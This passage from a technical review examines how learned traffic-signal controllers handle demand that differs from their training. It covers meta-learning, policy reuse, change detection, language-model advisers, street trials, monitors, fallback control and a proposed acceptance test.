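| Controller | Distance 0 (training flows) | Distance 0.01 | Distance 0.05 | Distance 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 141 | 283 | 404 | 690 |
| PressLight | 127 | 293 | 331 | 706 |
| PressLight with MAML | 120 | 179 | 221 | 561 |
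| FRAP | 138 | 169 | 244 | 530 |
| MetaLight | 109 | 157 | 226 | 605 |
| GeneraLight | 106 | 106 | 118 | 459 |

Up to a distance of 0.05, GeneraLight's travel time rose by 11 percent, while DQN's almost tripled. At 0.1 GeneraLight failed too, with a travel time more than four times as long as on the training flows. On networks of 5 and 16 junctions, GeneraLight again had the shortest mean travel times, 6 to 17 percent below the best alternative on the new flows.

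GeneraLight continues to learn during the test, so these are not zero-shot results. The test flows are also synthetic, and a distance of 0.05 does not translate directly into vehicles per hour, so a city could not place its own evening peak on the curve. Liu and colleagues compared GeneraLight only with other learned controllers, none of which had trained at a distance of 0.1. We therefore cannot tell how much of the 459 seconds better control could have avoided, or whether actuated control would have done as well.

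The table makes the contribution of meta-learning look clearer than it is. FRAP without meta-learning did better than PressLight with it at distances of 0.01 and 0.1. Adding MAML to FRAP increased its travel time at both distances, and in the 16-junction road network MAML made PressLight worse at every distance. The design of the neural network evidently matters as much as the method for setting its starting weights.

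In a case study comparing GeneraLight and MetaLight, two surges of vehicles arrived, at about 500 and 750 seconds. The number of vehicles in the network rose sharply under both methods, then fell back under GeneraLight but kept rising under MetaLight. GeneraLight does not choose a new cluster during a surge, so its recovery came from its starting weights and continued learning. Liu and colleagues suggest choosing the cluster again at set times, such as every four hours, but a two-hour peak could begin and end between choices.

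### Choosing among stored policies

A controller can also keep complete policies for several kinds of traffic and use whichever fits. In *Enhancing Traffic Signal Control through Model-based Reinforcement Learning and Policy Reuse*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) do this with two algorithms. PLight trains a policy on one traffic scenario, along with a network that predicts the next observation from the current one and the chosen action. PRLight uses a pool of these agents to control new traffic, and the predictive networks help it choose among them.

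Every few decisions, PRLight compares what each stored model predicted with what the junction actually observed. It adds up the prediction errors, giving recent ones more weight, and calls the negative of this total D. The probability of choosing policy k is then

pₖ = exp(Dₖ) / Σᵢ exp(Dᵢ)

If three policies have total errors of 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, PRLight chooses them with probabilities of 67, 24 and 9 percent. It usually follows the policy whose model fits best but sometimes tries the others. A new agent trains on the resulting experience. This agent also belongs to the pool, so PRLight chooses it more often as its predictions improve.

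Prediction errors can reveal differences in demand that don't show up in a single count of waiting cars. If 900 cars an hour are arriving, an average of 2.5 join the queue over the next ten seconds, compared with 1.7 if 600 an hour are arriving. That difference is smaller than the random variation, which is more than one car either way, so a controller has to add up errors over many decisions before it can infer much about the arrival rate.

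Li and colleagues compared PRLight with four learned controllers that trained from scratch in CityFlow. The table gives average travel time in seconds. In the New York test, the pool held policies from the two Chinese cities.

| Test network | PRLight after 3 episodes | Best other after 3 episodes | PRLight at the end | Best other at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jinan, 12 junctions | 382 | 540 | 376 | 375 |
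| Hangzhou, 16 junctions | 488 | 758 | 474 | 498 |
| New York, 196 junctions | 1,189 | 1,270 | 1,055 | 1,044 |

Most of the benefit comes in the first few episodes, and by the end of training other designs had caught up in Jinan and New York. PRLight's final travel times were still 16 to 27 percent shorter than those of PLight, which has the same network but learned from scratch. This suggests that the stored policies helped the new agent learn, beyond giving it a better start.

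Three episodes take little time in a simulator, where each covers one hour of a given traffic pattern, but a controller on a street would need three evenings to go through three evening peaks. The comparison does not include conventional controllers, and the Jinan and Hangzhou demands are synthetic. In the Hangzhou test, half the vehicles at each junction turn left and a fifth go straight, which is unusual for a city grid.

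*CROSS* combines the stored behaviours within a single neural network, using a design called a mixture of experts. One part of the network predicts the junction's next state and matches the prediction to six learned traffic patterns. Another part, the router, uses the match to activate two of six small expert networks and blends their outputs. This happens at every decision. No weights change after training, so the tests on new road networks are zero-shot.

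The researchers trained CROSS on three synthetic networks. On the hardest of these, its average trip time was 344 seconds, compared with 817 for MaxPressure, although these averages include only vehicles that finished their trips. The researchers then ran CROSS on five traffic recordings from Jinan and Hangzhou, where both the roads and the demand were new, and its average trip times were 7 to 10 percent longer than MaxPressure's on all five. CROSS still did better than a fixed-time plan on every recording and better than two other learned controllers on most measures, so recognising patterns appears to have helped.

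### Learning on live traffic

GeneraLight and PRLight keep learning from the traffic they control. A controller that never stopped learning could in principle follow any change in demand, including slow drift over years. Alegre and colleagues tested agents that kept learning while the traffic pattern changed every 20,000 simulated steps. Once trained on balanced traffic, the agents had a total waiting time of about 500 seconds, compared with 2,200 under a fixed plan, but they needed time to recover after the first change.

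Recovery takes time because each update corrects only part of the error. With the learning rate of 0.1 that Alegre and colleagues used, one update moves a stored value a tenth of the way to its new target, so removing 90 percent of the old error takes 22 updates. That takes 22 minutes if the agent meets a given situation once per 60-second cycle, and longer in practice because the targets also contain old estimates. When demand at the example junction shifts from 600 and 600 to 900 and 300, a controller that kept its old greens for 22 minutes would build up an extra queue of 55 cars. Raising the learning rate speeds up recovery but makes the agent react to chance bunches of arrivals.

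The agent also has to explore, because if it always takes the action with the highest estimated value, it may never find out that a longer green now works better. Alegre and colleagues had their agents take a random action 5 percent of the time. With a decision every five seconds, that is about 36 random decisions an hour at each junction. Some of these match what the agent would have done anyway, but others cut off a green while a queue is still moving. Minimum and maximum green times limit the harm. GeneraLight's warm-up consists entirely of random decisions and takes place just when the controller meets unfamiliar traffic.

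A controller can also lose earlier abilities while it learns new ones. *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 study of simulated parking, calls this catastrophic forgetting. The queue-only agents described earlier had this problem. A signal controller with the same problem could have to relearn how to handle the morning peak every day.

Keeping a store of old experience, as DQN does, reduces forgetting but slows adaptation. If most of the stored data come from last month, most updates still train the agent for last month's traffic. A small store follows current demand closely but soon contains no examples from other times of day. Keeping the newest examples from each period of the day would avoid some of this conflict.

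Another technique, elastic weight consolidation, penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas (2025) found in *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods* that it can conflict with safety limits. They tested simulated robots that had a speed limit and suddenly lost the use of a joint. An agent trained with this technique broke the speed limit, while one trained with a method designed to respect such limits forgot its earlier skills. At a traffic signal, fixed rules outside the policy can enforce minimum greens and clearance times. Softer limits, such as a maximum wait on a side street, are more likely to be broken because they usually depend on the reward.

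### Detecting that traffic has changed

An agent can avoid overwriting its morning policy if it recognises that the afternoon needs a separate one. *Dealing with Non-Stationary Environments Using Context Detection* (da Silva, Basso and colleagues, 2006) introduced RL-CD, a method that does this. The agent keeps several models of its environment, each with its own policy, and uses the model that currently predicts best. If none of them predicts well, it starts a new one. PRLight's use of prediction errors follows the same principle.

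They tried the method on a three-by-three grid of junctions with two unbalanced traffic patterns. Each agent observed only which of three occupancy levels each incoming road was at, and it chose among three signal plans prepared in advance. *Reinforcement learning-based control of traffic lights in non-stationary environments* (Oliveira, Bazzan and colleagues, 2006) then applied the method in a microscopic simulator, where random driver behaviour, such as unpredictable braking, adds to the changes in traffic. Neither experiment tests the method with the much larger choice of actions that current controllers have.

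Context QL, from Padakandla, Prabuchandran and Bhatnagar (2019) in *Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Environments*, uses a statistical test to detect changes in the pattern of observations, actions and rewards, and keeps a separate table of values for each environment. When the environment alternated between two conditions, Context QL earned more total reward than ordinary Q-learning, which has to relearn after each change. The method assumes that changes are infrequent enough for data to accumulate between them, and that their order is usually known. Regular weekday peaks fit these assumptions, but accidents and sporting events do not.

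A test detects large changes in traffic faster than small ones. If arrivals on one approach rise from 600 to 900 an hour, a detector counts about 30 cars in two minutes instead of 20. Chance alone moves a count of 20 by four or five cars, so the evidence of a rise is suggestive after two minutes and overwhelming after ten. A rise from 600 to 700 is much harder to detect. Half an hour of counting gives 350 cars instead of 300, with a chance variation of about 17. Even this smaller rise can hurt a controller's performance, as the memorised timetable showed. A more sensitive test would catch it sooner but would also raise more false alarms, switching policies when nothing had changed.

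Demand that rises gradually is even harder to handle because it has no single moment of change to detect. A controller has to decide how many kinds of traffic to distinguish, and it may switch back and forth between policies when traffic is near the boundary between two kinds. Requiring stronger evidence to leave a policy than to stay with it would prevent this, but would also delay switches.

### Switching by the clock

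Cities already switch between stored plans by time of day, and they could do the same with separately trained policies. The table compares this approach with the other methods.

| Method | What triggers a change | Learning on live traffic | Response to traffic unlike any in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-of-day policies | The clock | None | Continues with the scheduled policy |
| GeneraLight | Cluster prediction after a random warm-up | Throughout | Starts from the predicted cluster and learns |
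| PRLight | Prediction errors, checked every few decisions | Throughout | Follows the stored policies that fit best while training a new one |
| RL-CD | Poor predictions from the current model | Throughout | Starts a new model |
| CROSS | Predicted traffic pattern at every decision | None | Blends the two experts it rates highest |

Switching policies by time of day requires no detection of traffic changes, so it avoids detection delays and false alarms, and the switch can come a few minutes before the peak begins. Each policy has its own weights, so training one cannot make another forget what it learned. All the junctions can also switch at the same time, whereas PRLight chooses a policy for each junction separately and may leave neighbours with policies that work poorly together.

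However, switching while a queue remains can cause trouble. Suppose 150 extra cars are still waiting on one approach of the example junction when the evening peak ends and arrivals fall to 300 an hour on each phase. The peak plan can serve 750 cars an hour on that approach's phase, so it would clear the extra queue in 20 minutes. The off-peak plan, with 10 seconds of green in a 30-second cycle, can serve 600 and would take 30 minutes. A learned off-peak policy might do worse than the off-peak plan, since its training may never have included such a queue. Starting some off-peak training episodes with queues left by the peak would prepare it, and delaying the switch until the queues are short would also help.

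Unforeseen events remain the main weakness of relying on the clock. A controller that recognises traffic patterns can react to such events, but only with what it has stored or can quickly learn. GeneraLight must assign every flow to one of its clusters, even a flow that resembles none of them. PRLight's softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between its models' errors, so it chooses almost at random when every stored model is wrong by a similar amount. The size of the smallest error would be a useful warning that no model fits. Taschin and colleagues propose that a controller should detect when traffic is outside the range where its learned policy is reliable and hand control to a different type of policy. MaxPressure is a natural candidate, since it did better than every learned controller on the five recordings from Jinan and Hangzhou.

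The two approaches could also work together, with the clock choosing the usual policy for the hour and a detector overriding it when traffic counts clearly differ from those expected. The controller would then need more evidence to declare an exceptional morning peak than to confirm a normal one, which is a reasonable way to keep false alarms low.

### Language models as controllers and advisers

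Several recent projects use large language models, whose general knowledge might help in situations missing from a signal controller's training. *DGLight* (2026) cites the poor performance of learned policies in unseen conditions as one reason to use them. It adapts Llama3-8b, a small, openly available language model, with training guided by a DQN's value estimates. The model gives written reasons for its choices.

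In *OracleTSC* (2026), a small language model's general knowledge was not enough to make it a good signal controller. Without special training, its average travel time at one simulated junction was 595 seconds, about as long as under a fixed-time plan. Fine-tuning reduced this to 147 seconds, still longer than the 100 to 120 seconds of specialised reinforcement-learning controllers. Much stronger language models now exist, so these results are weak evidence of what current ones could do. The results also cover one junction and do not measure how well the model copes with changed demand.

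*Virtual Traffic Police* (Wei, Wang and Yang, 2026) argues against giving a language model direct control of the lights. Phase changes must be decided in under a second, which is hard for a large model, and a model that misstates the traffic could give a green to a blocked road. In their design, an ordinary adaptive controller still runs the signal, and the language model adjusts the controller's settings when an incident occurs. The model receives the time, place and type of incident, looks up related traffic reports, and estimates how the incident affects quantities such as a lane's saturation flow.

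At the example junction, suppose an accident reduces the saturation flow on one phase from 1,800 to 1,200 vehicles an hour while arrivals stay at 600. Under the old timing, only 500 an hour can now get through, so a queue grows. With the corrected saturation flow, Webster's formula gives a 120-second cycle with 66 seconds of green for the affected phase and 44 for the other. The language model has to supply only the new saturation flow, and the controller calculates the timing. If the model's estimate is somewhat wrong, the controller produces a poor split of green time instead of an arbitrary sequence of lights.

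Wei and colleagues tested this arrangement with two adaptive controllers in four simulated cases and found that it made control during incidents considerably more efficient. The incidents in their examples mainly reduce the capacity of a road, whereas the overfitting problem concerns changes in arrivals and turning ratios. A camera or a driver can report a crash, but there may be no report when a closed motorway exit sends a few hundred extra vehicles an hour towards a junction, so the controller would still have to infer that change from its own counts.

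## What changing demand means for installing these controllers

A learned controller installed in a city has to handle changing demand for years, but most tests cover a few simulated hours. Street trials could show how the controllers cope, and at least two have taken place. The British sensor company VivaCity had its system controlling three junctions in Greater Manchester by the middle of 2020, and Müller led a project, finished in August 2022, in which a learned controller ran a junction in the German town of Lemgo. Even so, Müller and Sabatelli wrote in 2023 that nobody had ever deployed reinforcement learning for traffic signals in the real world, and Jiang, Xiong and colleagues made the same claim in *GuideLight* (2024). They may have meant permanent installations, which are still rare.

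### Learned signals on real streets

Three trials have a published comparison with conventional control.

| Place | Junctions | Time covered | Compared with | Vehicle journey times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater Manchester | 15 over four years | First junction in January 2020; one later ran from 7 am to 7 pm | Existing control | 23% shorter at one Salford junction |
| Cambridge | 4 chosen for the pilot | 12 months planned, from 2021 | Recalibrated MOVA | Similar |
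| Lemgo | 1 | Nine comparisons of one to several hours | Conventional control | About 10% shorter |

VivaCity trains its agent in a simulation calibrated with data from its own cameras, and the agent then sets the lights from live camera data. In a company paper excerpted in Highways News' *Three years of developing AI for traffic signals*, VivaCity describes a single agent that controlled five junctions on a busy corridor. At another site, the system ran unmonitored during the day in a test against the existing control. The company says the system adapted to changes in volume and turning proportions without a timetable of signal plans.

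In early results from this continuous control, journey times were 30 percent shorter on key routes. According to the same paper, leaving SCOOT uncalibrated can cause a loss of up to 30 percent, so some of the gain may come from comparison with outdated settings. The Cambridge pilot used a freshly recalibrated version of MOVA, a widely used British controller for single junctions, as its comparison. Connecting Cambridgeshire, the county's digital programme, reports similar journey times for motor traffic and benefits for pedestrians and cyclists. According to its *Smart Signals Pilot presentation 21 July 2021* (2021), only one of the pilot's two areas, the Robin Hood junction, ran under MOVA, so the comparison probably rests on one junction.

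A learned controller that matched a recalibrated system would still be valuable to a city that can't afford regular recalibration. But learned controllers can also go out of date, and the Cambridge figures do not show how one would perform several years after training.

*KI zur Steuerung von Lichtsignalanlagen* (Müller, 2024) compared periods with very similar traffic in Lemgo, at medium and high volumes only. Travel time within the cameras' view fell by about 10 percent on average. Location data from vehicles up to 300 metres away in each direction also showed a reduction, so the controller had not simply moved the queue out of sight. The agent was trained on volumes measured in the rush hour, according to Fraunhofer's *Traffic lights controlled using artificial intelligence*, and the street test left out quiet traffic, where the peak-trained agents in the Taoyuan simulation had struggled.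 Matching the periods by volume makes the comparison fair, but it also excludes unusual days.

A fourth system, described in *Traffic-R1* (Zou, Yang and colleagues, 2025), is a small language model fine-tuned by reinforcement learning. It trained first on 3,000 traffic situations for which human experts had approved the right phase, then in a simulated 16-junction grid with randomly generated traffic. It now manages signals that affect more than 55,000 drivers a day. Average queues fell by more than 5 percent, and operators' workload roughly halved. Training on random traffic is a form of domain randomisation, but the average gain does not show how much this training helped on unusual days.

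Larger projects use other methods, or at least do not describe their controllers as reinforcement learning. Beijing Daily's *北京19个路口上线AI红绿灯，拥堵指数下降约19%* (2026) covers 19 junctions where a large model analyses flows and queues and can generate about 200 timing plans in 50 seconds. Speeds rose by about 21 percent in one area with 13 of those junctions, but the article contrasts the system with timings that stay the same all day, which are easy to beat. Another 62 Beijing junctions use a system that cut average delay at the main ones by at least 15 percent, according to Beijing Daily's *“AI交警”上岗北京朝阳62个路口，朝阳路等灯次数少了一半* (2026). In Shanghai, AI helps ease congestion at more than 1,200 junctions, according to People's Daily Online's *上海でAIが1200か所以上の交差点の渋滞緩和に貢献* (2026).

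The controller in US DOT's *A Real-Time AI-Assisted Traffic Signal Control System in San Anselmo, California* (2026) simulates the coming traffic up to ten times a second and picks the best of the permitted signal plans. Since August 2025 it has run one busy junction, where time spent in traffic fell by about 30 percent. It works out each decision from current positions and speeds, so it has no training demand to overfit, and its success is weak evidence about learned policies. It can still choose badly if its simulation is wrong.

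Other learned controllers have not been used on real streets. Fraunhofer IOSB-INA's *Project KISLEK*, the successor to the Lemgo project, planned to evaluate linked junctions in a simulation of a street in Bremerhaven. In Ingolstadt, Eckel's *KI-basierte Verkehrsoptimierung* (2025) described agents trained with real flow data and origin-destination matrices, and called a street test realistic in the near future.

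### Learned speed limits on a motorway

In the largest comparable deployment, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained agents in a simulator and transferred the policy directly to 67 speed-limit controllers along 17 miles of Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. By April 2024 the system had made about 10 million decisions, affecting 8 million trips.

Action masking removes forbidden speed limits before the policy chooses, and further guards check the result against the rules of the state's transport department and traffic management centre. The policy ran without the guards intervening up to 98 percent of the time. Zhang and colleagues also measured how far real observations differed from simulated ones, and found the policy robust to the difference.

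Signal projects could copy all of this, but the I-24 result does not carry over directly, because an unsuitable speed limit slows drivers down, while an unsuitable green split can overload an approach for as long as it is in use. A low rate of interventions is also limited evidence that a controller's decisions are good, because guards check only whether a decision is permitted.

### Counts, simulators and retraining

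A simulator needs volumes and turning ratios, and neither is easy to measure. Jiang and colleagues say that in most cities the only reliable measurement is traffic flow, sampled every 5 or 15 minutes. A detector at the stop line counts only the cars that get through, not all those that arrive. If the example junction runs 25-second greens while 900 cars an hour arrive on one phase, the detector counts 750 an hour. An engineer who calibrates the simulator to that figure leaves out the overload. Detectors upstream of the queue, or measurements of how fast the queue grows, would reveal the other 150 cars an hour.

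Measuring turning ratios requires detectors that distinguish the movements. A loop in a lane shared by through and turning cars can't do this, but a camera that follows each car can. Highways News mentions a purchasing framework for automated turning counts in north-east England, led by Newcastle City Council. Even perfect detectors give noisy estimates over short periods. If 150 cars pass in 15 minutes and a fifth usually turn left, chance moves the measured share by about three percentage points either way. Averaging the same quarter-hour over 20 weekdays reduces the error to less than one point, but it also hides the unusual days.

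Traffic counts also become outdated because, as Müller and Sabatelli note, volumes change when businesses or schools open or close. Every town consulted for Fraunhofer IOSB-INA's *WhitePaper KI4LSA* confirmed that signal settings become less suitable over time. Some of the towns' installations had been running for up to 29 years.

Outdated turning counts can do more harm than outdated totals. If traffic at the example junction grows by 10 percent on both phases, Webster's formulas give an average delay of 33.7 seconds under the old timing plan and 31.7 under the best new one, a difference of 2 seconds per driver. If 100 cars an hour move from one phase to the other and total traffic stays the same, the difference is nearly 13 seconds. A city with a small budget for counts should therefore spend it on turning movements first.

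The computing needed for retraining is modest compared with the work of building and checking the simulator. *Adaptive Traffic Signal Control based on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a simulated corridor of seven junctions. Agents at junctions with four or fewer phases converged within 300 half-hour episodes, or 150 simulated hours, and those at junctions with seven or eight phases needed two to three times as many. Training separate policies for three periods of the day, each with five random seeds, would take 4,500 to 6,750 simulated hours for one of these larger junctions, but computers can run many simulations at once.

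Fraunhofer IOSB-INA's *Zukunft der Ampel wird weiter erforscht* (2022) reports that the Lemgo team, whose project had about €1.2 million of federal funding, planned to equip ten junctions but managed only one because of the effort of retrofitting. The funding also paid for research, so it is not the price of equipping one junction. According to Future Transport News' *Vivacity’s Smart Junctions Journey for Traffic Signals*, VivaCity has since more than halved the time needed to configure, calibrate and validate a simulation. Once cameras are in place, fresh counts cost little, which makes regular retraining more practical than it was in Lemgo.

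### Noticing that traffic has left the training range

A frozen policy produces no warning when traffic is unfamiliar, so the operator needs a separate monitor. VivaCity built alerts for system and performance problems before it left its Manchester junction unattended. An alert based on delay goes off only once drivers are waiting, but comparing current flows with those in training can give an earlier warning.

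If training covered up to 720 cars an hour on an approach that normally carries 600, the monitor could raise an alarm whenever more than 180 cars pass an upstream detector in 15 minutes. With random arrivals, ordinary traffic would set it off about once every three days if it ran for 12 hours a day. Requiring two such quarter-hours in a row would cut false alarms to about one a year. But if demand jumped to 900 cars an hour, the alarm would take about half an hour to go off, and by then an extra queue of 75 cars would have built up under the memorised timetable.

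A monitor that checks each approach separately can miss new demand patterns, because every flow can lie within its own training range while the combination is new. This happens, for example, when two conflicting movements that normally peak at different hours peak together. The monitor should therefore also compute the sum of flow ratios, Y, and the distance between current demand and the nearest training pattern. It should treat a queue that reaches the end of the detection zone as a warning in itself.

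When the monitor raises an alarm, the usual fallback is a conventional controller. The proposal for one London corridor in TfL's *Traffic Signal Supplemantary Report (TSSR)* added SCOOT to every site and specified vehicle actuation as the fallback at two isolated sites. Actuated control is a natural fallback for a learned controller because it isn't trained on a particular range of traffic. But if nobody updates its maximum green times for years, it may be as outdated as the policy it replaces.

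The learned controller and its fallback may also depend on the same equipment. In Lemgo, the 60 GHz wireless link from the sensors had outages, and the team found a 5 GHz link more stable. Müller and Sabatelli show a rainy-night camera image in which the system missed a car. VivaCity says the external evaluation in Cambridge found its sensors as accurate as loops by day and night. Keeping the old loops for the fallback would still let the fallback work when the cameras fail.

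As with switching between policies, the learned controller should resume control only after flows have stayed within the training range for some time and the queues have cleared.

### What safety rules guarantee

Müller and Sabatelli place a rule-based unit between the agent and the lights. The agent can request only eight phases, none of which gives green to vehicle streams that would collide. If the unit doesn't allow a requested phase, the signal stays as it is or moves to the next permitted phase. The unit also enforces minimum and maximum phase durations and the clearance times between phases. Traffic engineers wrote these rules in professional signal software, and the rules apply even when the agent chooses badly.

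None of this prevents a long queue. If the rules at the example junction require every green to last between 10 and 60 seconds, an overfitted policy could give 10 seconds to a road with 900 arrivals an hour and 60 seconds to a quiet one. With 10 seconds of lost time, the cycle lasts 80 seconds and at most 225 cars an hour can leave the busy road. Its queue grows by 675 cars an hour even though every decision complies with the rules.

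A fixed phase order guarantees that every movement gets a turn. In a four-phase junction with 60-second maximum greens and 5 seconds lost at each change, a driver who just misses the green waits at most 200 seconds for the next one, though someone far back in a queue may wait through several cycles. Without a fixed order, the agent can alternate between two busy phases and never serve a third, even with maximum greens. A separate limit on each red would prevent this. Jiang and colleagues add that most signal controllers support only cyclic plans, and that unpredictable sequences confuse drivers. After the Cambridge trial, VivaCity introduced a choice between fixed and variable order.

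The agent in *GuideLight* works within such limits. Each cycle, it lengthens or shortens each phase by 5 seconds or leaves it alone, and it can't make a change that would take the cycle past its minimum or maximum length. These limits slow its response. It needs three cycles to move from 25 seconds for each phase to about 37.5 and 12.5 seconds, and it can't start until new counts arrive. If they come every 15 minutes, the queue on the busy approach in the 900 and 300 example may grow by 37 cars before the agent starts to adjust.

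Jiang and colleagues also require that the cycle never get shorter as flow increases, and they train the agent to imitate the cycle lengths of SCATS. An engineer can check any learned controller for the same relation between flow and cycle length. If the cycle stays the same from light to heavy traffic, the agent has probably learned a fixed timetable. If the cycle gets shorter as traffic grows, the agent's decisions outside the training range are suspect.

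### Who waits longer

When traffic is unusual, a policy trained to reduce total delay leaves side streets especially vulnerable, because long waits there barely change the total, as with the quiet left turns described earlier. Unusual traffic also tends to appear on side streets, for example when a main road closes and drivers divert through a residential street. An agent that has learned to treat that approach as nearly empty may give it a late or short green light.

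How well a controller serves pedestrians depends on how its reward counts them. In the Lemgo simulation, the agent receives the number of queued vehicles in each lane, but only a waiting time for each crossing. The reward sums these waiting times, so a crowd of 100 people leaving a stadium counts the same as one person. More training on busy pedestrian days would not fix this, because the agent can't observe the size of the crowd.

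Buses have a similar problem when the reward counts vehicles. Delaying a bus with 50 passengers by 30 seconds adds 1,500 passenger-seconds of delay, but the reward counts only 30 vehicle-seconds. The agent would delay the bus this long to save one second for each of 31 cars. Heavy unfamiliar traffic makes this worse, since there are more cars whose combined delay can outweigh the bus's. Weighting vehicles by their passengers would help, provided that detectors can recognise buses.

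The Cambridge pilot was meant to measure journey times for buses and other traffic, waiting and green times for cyclists, and waiting times and numbers for pedestrians. VivaCity used vehicle delay as its main measure and planned to add stopped time for pedestrians and cyclists later. The headline figure from Lemgo also covers only vehicles. Vehicle-only figures can't show whether a controller shortens car journeys at the expense of people on foot.

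### An acceptance test

A city can check for these problems before a controller operates any traffic lights. The table lists six requirements and the published simulation studies that come closest to each.

| Requirement | Closest published test | What that test leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Demand patterns held back from training, at a stated distance from it | Kwesiga and colleagues; Taschin and Tonguz | Changes in demand within the run |
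| A full day, including rising and falling traffic | Yan and colleagues; Alsaqabi | An incident |
| An incident that blocks part of the junction | Rodrigues and Azevedo | Actuated control tuned for the incident |
| Actuated control retimed for every pattern | Kwesiga and colleagues | Quiet nights and heavy overload |
| Delay on the worst pattern as well as on average | Pei and colleagues | Any conventional controller |
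| Several random seeds | Alsaqabi, with five | Volumes more than 15% from those in training |

None of these studies meets all six requirements. The simulation of a seven-junction corridor used a strong baseline, the actuated timings in use on the street. But its robustness test covered only a 5 percent increase and a 10 percent decrease in volume, both within the ordinary variation of a peak hour.

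A held-out pattern's distance from the training set should be measured to the nearest training pattern. A useful set would include a few patterns just outside the training range and a few far outside it, with some that change only the turning ratios and others that change only the volume. Each pattern should be listed with its v/c under the best timing, so that demand no timing could serve isn't mistaken for a controller failure. At least one pattern should have heavier traffic than any in training, for the reasons given earlier.

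The full day should run continuously, so that each period starts with the queues left by the last. The tester could then measure overshoot and settling time for each peak, as in the Delft thesis. Gains can vary widely over a day. *Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Signalized Traffic Corridor Control* (Shuvo, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) reports that, in a calibrated simulation of Coral Gables, Florida, agents applied at different time periods reduced delay by 4.9 to 19.9 percent compared with actuated control. To simulate the incident, the tester could close a lane for half an hour without telling the controller, then reopen it. The tester can use the same run to check whether the monitor raises an alarm and whether the fallback clears the queue.

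Engineers should retime the actuated baseline for each demand pattern, because the Cambridge result suggests that much of a learned controller's advantage can disappear against a well-timed baseline. Worst-case scores should use the difference between the two controllers on each pattern, and engineers should report separate results for each traffic movement, for pedestrians and for buses. A city might accept a learned policy that is slightly slower than actuated control on rare patterns, but it should decide how much slower before it sees the results.

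The seeds should vary the training as well as the random arrivals in the test runs, because one training run may learn to use the lane counts while another learns a fixed timetable. A city that retrains every year gets a new policy each time, and each new policy has to pass the test. Running the test in a different simulator, as Müller and Sabatelli did, would also expose policies that exploit quirks of the training simulator.

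The next stage is a trial on the street, and the approval of MOVA offers a precedent. *Microprocessor optimised vehicle actuation MOVA 20 site trial* reports that the British Department of Transport required a trial of 20 production units before approving the system, and that the trial showed how it performed under a wide range of site conditions and traffic flows. VivaCity has run trials at 15 Manchester junctions, but the published gain of 23 percent comes from one of them.

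Newer public documents focus more on goals and accountability. Plattform Lernende Systeme's *KI-basierte Verkehrs- und Mobilitätssteuerung* (2026), from a German expert network, discusses the targets and indicators that towns should use to steer such systems. The British government's public record of Greater Cambridge Partnership's *Smart Pedestrian Crossing Trial* states that traffic engineers define the rules for priorities and timings. A learned controller would need a fuller record that lists the demand it trained on, the date of the counts and the conditions for handing over to actuated control.
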